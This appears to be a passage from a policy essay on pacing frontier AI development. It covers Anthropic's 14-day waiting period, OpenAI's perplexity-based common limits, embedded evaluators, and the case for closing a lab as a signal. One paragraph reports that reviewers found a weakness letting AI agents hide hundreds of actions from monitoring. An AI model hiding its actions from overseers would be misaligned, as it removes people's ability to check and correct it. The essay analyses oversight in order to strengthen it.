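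He still thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he combines the slowdown with tighter chip controls and stronger protection against theft and distillation. He needs these measures because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, but he also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two would erase that lead unless China slowed down as well or the controls lengthened it. On these figures, American companies could slow down by a few months and stay ahead, and that may be all he can promise without China's agreement.

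Nonetheless, he now treats the speed of progress as a danger in itself and no longer thinks companies can be trusted to regulate themselves. By delaying a model for at least six weeks, he has also conceded that a careful lab can hold back alone for a while and remain influential. Anthropic therefore has to explain why it can hold back for six weeks but not for six months.

### A waiting period for new models

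Amodei compares his speed limit to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each model helps build the next, a compulsory wait between them gives people time to study a model before it influences its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has started with a voluntary version. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research.

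Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the waits between generations of Claude absurdly short. They would total 84 days if runaway self-improvement took six more generations to become decisive, an assumption he considers optimistic. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After Part 2, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

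The delay would be shorter than the sum of the waits because research would continue with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before. In a 60-day wait, a lab gets as much done with the old model as it would have in 50 days with the new one, so it loses only 10 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay more carefully in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI takeoff from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait at each generation would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait, as in Anthropic's version, by 37 days. The four-month delay is about a third of the shorter delay Amodei hopes for, and the 37-day delay is about a tenth.

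These estimates are at least as uncertain as the takeoff model behind them. They also measure total delay, but a control rod is mainly meant to keep people involved. A lab that finds something alarming on day 40 has a better chance of stopping if the new model isn't yet writing its successor's code. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, and the speed limit is only one of his five principles. But if a developer wants the year or two he describes, most of that time will have to come from the fifth principle, which could stop a model for as long as safety lags.

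The exemption for safety research also requires judgement. As Pachocki has said, OpenAI's work on alignment and capabilities tends to be intertwined, so a company could classify a fair amount of research as either. An embedded evaluator could check those classifications if they could see the projects.

### OpenAI's common limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree to limit how capable their models become until developers can monitor them better. He would judge capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen.

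OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and 0.69 means about 50%. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the figures Pachocki published.

| Log-perplexity | What appeared at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
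| about 0.91 | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not known; Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

He stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. He also expects current ways of checking alignment to keep getting worse, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could begin as soon as 2027. A perplexity limit would therefore stop developers before they reach a range where they expect surprises, without anyone having to predict them. This is an advantage over company thresholds, which each cover a danger that somebody has already thought of.

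Perplexity is a poor measure of improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI improved its models in that time mostly by training them to reason. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system. Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to the limit than they are. Measuring per character would remove much of that difference. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, however, and Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is highly useful.

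Eight days later, and hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, since people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes their promise that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They think every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

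In 2015 Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first. OpenAI now says it doesn't want a race with a single winner. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI wants shared standards so that caution does not put a company "at a competitive disadvantage". The worry about rivals is the same, but OpenAI now uses it to argue for common rules instead of speed.

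Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the main difference between the two plans is that OpenAI would have the labs agree on limits, while Amodei would put them into law. It adds that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Until those details are settled, a lab that respects the limit still has to guess whether its rivals do.

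Even so, Pachocki's proposal improves on the competitor clauses, which could let two careful companies both keep going. With a common limit, both would stop at the same point. OpenAI has also agreed to keep publishing its scores. This gives competitors useful information about its progress, a small sacrifice that makes an agreement easier for everyone else.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says. He objects that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei made them, and that Anthropic could revise them when they became inconvenient. Karpf also writes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale.

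Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments require banks to admit those supervisors. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the industry's funders match the engineers' salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. He thinks their position would resemble that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron.

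An early example supports both sides. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The reviewers were clearly useful, since they found and disclosed real problems. But they had no power to insist on checking the repairs, and Karpf thinks only a government can provide that kind of power.

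Amodei partly answers this objection in his second essay, where he calls for mandatory testing and government power to block a model. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes the opposite complaint. He argues that Amodei has thought about how to align AI but not about how to align the officials who could stop it. He also expects the leading labs, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

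There is a real risk that incumbents will shape the rules, but Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, which very few newcomers can afford to train. Someone will set the pace of AI development with or without a regulator. At present the executives of a few companies set it, each watching the others. A regulator at least has no financial stake in the outcome and can be sued or replaced after an election.

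### Running two races at once

Mowshowitz's objection is more fundamental because it would apply even under good regulation. He argues that the race to the top makes sense only if careful operations and moderate caution can reduce AI's risks to an acceptable level, and he says Amodei asserts that they can without arguing for it. If Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires, as Mowshowitz believes, then getting rivals to adopt them achieves too little to justify also speeding up those rivals' progress. He adds that Anthropic could pursue the race to the top from second place.

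Amodei's best reply is that a leader has more influence, and the events of the autumn provide some evidence for this. A company far behind the frontier could not have made news with a six-week delay, or drawn a matching promise from OpenAI about evaluators. But OpenAI made its most expensive pauses because of its own accidents, and Google kept releasing models throughout. So far, other companies have followed Anthropic's example on evaluators and proposals much more than on delay.

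Some politicians reject pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The ban is much closer to a red line than anything Amodei proposes. It would bind only American companies, so the argument about China fully applies to it. That argument is weaker if the fear is that nobody could control a superintelligence, whoever built it.

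### Closing a company as a signal

The most drastic suggestion is that one frontier company should close and say publicly that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. Supporters of the idea expect governments to take notice when a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gives up its business out of fear, though they don't expect the other labs to follow at once. Several labs have said they would slow down if others did, and a closure would show them that at least one competitor meant it.

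The obvious objection to leaving the frontier is that the company would lose its safety research. Supporters reply that it could stop building models and spend its remaining money on safety and coordination. Much of that research needs no new frontier model, and other labs might grant access to theirs. Investors might sue, but that seems a poor reason to risk human extinction, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it more freedom to put its mission ahead of profit.

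Karnofsky's case against pausing alone also applies to a closure. Rivals might treat it as an opportunity, and a public that sees no disaster might decide that the company had raised a false alarm. People might also think the company had run out of money. Probably only OpenAI or Anthropic could avoid that suspicion, and Anthropic would be more convincing now than before its record share sale.

The invented numbers from the discussion of racing illustrate how large an effect a closure would need. In that example, the risk is 10% if the developer crosses the line and 30% if its rival does, and the rival has an 80% chance of crossing if the developer abstains. Suppose that the developer could halve that chance to 40% by crossing, which is a generous assumption. The total risk would then be about 21%. Closing the company would lead to the same total risk if it lowered the rival's chance of crossing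 from 80% to about 69%. If losing the company's safety research also raised the rival's own risk from 30% to 35%, the rival's chance of crossing would have to fall to about 59%.

Closing the company could do better than staying in the race even if it persuaded only some of the people who matter. But the company could try it only once, and if it failed there would be one fewer careful lab. A long pause would send a weaker signal, but the company could repeat or reverse it, and it would be sensible to try that first.

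### Other ways to be careful

A developer that doubts the frontier argument has several choices besides leading and closing.

| Choice | What it could slow | What the developer keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay second | The pace at the very front | Strong models to study, most of its revenue and much of its influence | A close follower can make the leader hurry |
| Restrict releases | Misuse by the public | Its research lead | Self-improvement continues inside the company |
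| Pause if others do | The whole field | Its position until the others agree | One refusal is enough to cancel it |
| Exit | Its own contribution | Its money and staff, for a while | It can't easily return |

Staying second fits the most modest version of the frontier argument best, and Anthropic roughly did this with its first two public versions of Claude. The size of the gap matters, though, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its pursuer is. A lab a few weeks behind may add nearly as much pressure as one in front, while a lab six months behind would add much less and could still study models that were recently the best in the world.

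Musk described the option of restricting releases, and Anthropic chose it in November. This protects the public from misuse, but a model that a company doesn't sell can still help build the next one, and may even do more of that work because customers aren't using the computers. Under the 14-day rule, by contrast, Anthropic may sell a new model immediately but may not use it to improve its successors. A lab worried about both misuse and self-improvement would need both restrictions.

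A conditional pause would do the most good if it worked, because developers would no longer have to fear that a rival would pull ahead. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", which is too harsh if the offer makes agreement more likely. But a rival can accept an offer only if it specifies which developers have to join, what they would stop doing, how they would check each other and the deadline for answering. Pachocki's proposal for common limits comes closest, but it doesn't give a number for those limits.
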